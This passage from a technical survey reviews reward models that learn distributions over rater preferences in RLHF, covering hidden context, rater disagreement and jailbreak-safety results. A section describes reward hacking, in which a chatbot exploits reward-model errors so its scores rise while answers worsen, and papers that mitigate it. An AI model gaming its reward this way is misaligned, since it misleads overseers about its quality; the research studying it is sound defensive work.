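Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes. Information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, matters greatly to a few users and slightly bothers the rest. If an answer with this information is worth 10 points to 20% of users and −1 to the other 80%, its average value is 1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons with an answer that omits the information, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower. They prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank answers by their average value. The ranking is usually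 right if hidden context adds the same distribution of variation to every answer's value.

### Distributional preference learning

Their alternative outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$L = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

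where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The categorical version predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores instead. The spread represents differences in hidden context, which do not vanish with more data, so it is an aleatoric estimate.

As with noisy logits, a single pair cannot determine both the gap between the means and the spread, because the loss depends only on their ratio. Comparisons with other answers provide more information. Suppose an answer has a mean of 0, and two opponents have means of −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The answer should beat them 92% and 8% of the time, respectively, if its own standard deviation is 1, but 74% and 26% of the time if it is 3. If each answer appears in only one pair, the network has to pool similar answers to find such patterns.

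Siththaranjan and colleagues' main experiment used a dataset in which raters had judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts revealed which rule applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite rule. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the resulting dataset and tested it on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to elicit harmful answers).

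| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
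| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking replies by the low end of their score distributions, which penalises replies that the two rules judge differently. Learning a distribution did not help by itself. The models also detected the mixture of rules. In mean-variance models, the replies explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores when each model was trained on one rule, but 0.53 when a model was trained on both. However, the experiment compared two sets of instructions instead of raters with different tastes, and it did not train a chatbot on the scores.

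### Learned variance and disagreement between raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models against real disagreement among raters. Raters disagreed about which of two answers was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Most disagreements involved matters such as length, format or a vague prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

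Their mean-variance model learns from graded verdicts, in which a score difference within 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. These thresholds fix the scale of the scores, which win-or-lose labels leave undetermined. If two answers have equal means and a combined standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and a strong preference from 31% of raters in each direction. With win-or-lose labels, it would predict an even split in both cases.

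The table compares models based on Llama 3 8B. Detection is the chance that a pair with strong disagreement gets a higher disagreement score than a pair on which raters agree, so guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 43.8% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
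| Mean and variance, win-or-lose labels | 53.3% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 64.8% |

The learned variances therefore tracked disagreement only weakly. They contributed even less than these results suggest, because the mean-variance models' disagreement score also used the gap between the means.

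*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that models predicting the variance of graded ratings reach rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual variance on three datasets, close to the range for image classifiers on ImageNet. Some models trained on the whole distribution of ratings did better than models trained on the variance directly, probably because the number of raters was small. For Gaussian ratings, a variance computed from four raters has a standard error of 82% of the true variance, so a network that fits these variances closely learns mostly sampling noise.

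A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot represent two opposing groups of raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that ratings often form such clusters, and trains a model whose output can have several peaks. Its output had several peaks more often for answers that raters disagreed on more. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) also fine-tunes a language model to predict the full distribution of raters' preferences.

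Part of the variation comes from raters who are inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's judgments varied within a theme. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually, with no separate group of bad raters to remove. It is also hard to estimate a rater's reliability from few labels. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), most estimates lay between 0.5 and 0.8, and the very low ones came mainly from raters who had labelled few examples. If each rater judges an answer only once, the data show only the combined effect of differing tastes and inconsistency, and a learned variance includes both.

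### Effects on reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a chatbot learns to exploit errors in the reward model, so that its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learned variance reduces it. Its reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the two answers' Gaussians. This is Kendall and Gal's noisy-logit classifier with the two answers as classes, so many combinations of variance and gap between the means again predict the same preferences.

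The method measures an answer's uncertainty by how much its score distribution overlaps with those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the overlap is $e^{-\Delta^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. Training subtracts ten times the average overlap from the mean score.

Sun and colleagues trained a chatbot with 3 billion weights and had another language model compare its answers with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. Three ways of combining five reward models gave peaks between 47.0% and 50.3% after 896 steps. With the overlap penalty, the win rate peaked higher, at 54.7%, and began to decline later, after 960 steps. Subtracting the standard deviation itself worked less well.

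This gain probably did not come from measuring disagreement. In a separate test, the overlap rose as Sun and colleagues reversed up to half of the training labels, as an aleatoric estimate should. But reversing labels also brings the mean scores closer together, which increases the overlap even if $\sigma$ stays the same. If the original labels were unanimous, the Bradley–Terry gap would fall from 2.20 with 10% of labels reversed to 0.41 with 40%, and with $\sigma$ fixed at 1, the overlap would rise from 0.55 to 0.98. The penalty is also smallest for answers with extreme scores, because they overlap least with the others, even though an extreme score may be an error.

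Some training methods make such errors worse. One common method samples several answers to a prompt and standardises each score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If four answers score 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and a fifth wrongly scores 5, the fifth gets a standardised score of 2.0, and the best of the others drops from 1.4 to −0.4. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts an interval for each score and treats its width as heteroscedastic noise, which it separates from real differences between answers. The errors it targets come from answers unlike the training data, so much of this "noise" is epistemic. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also addresses uncertainty in the reward model, after finding that different reward models scored the same answers very differently. In one of its examples, accounting for the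 variance reduced the chance of getting a worse chatbot from 39% to 0.15%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates one kind of uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble and another from several human ratings per item, and lowers scores for both. It assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by a function of the uncertainty. Disagreement between raters cannot guarantee this bound, because raters may all prefer the same confident but false answer.

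Penalising disagreement can also hurt minorities. In the Pell Grant example, ranking by a low quantile would score the information at −1, although its average value is positive.
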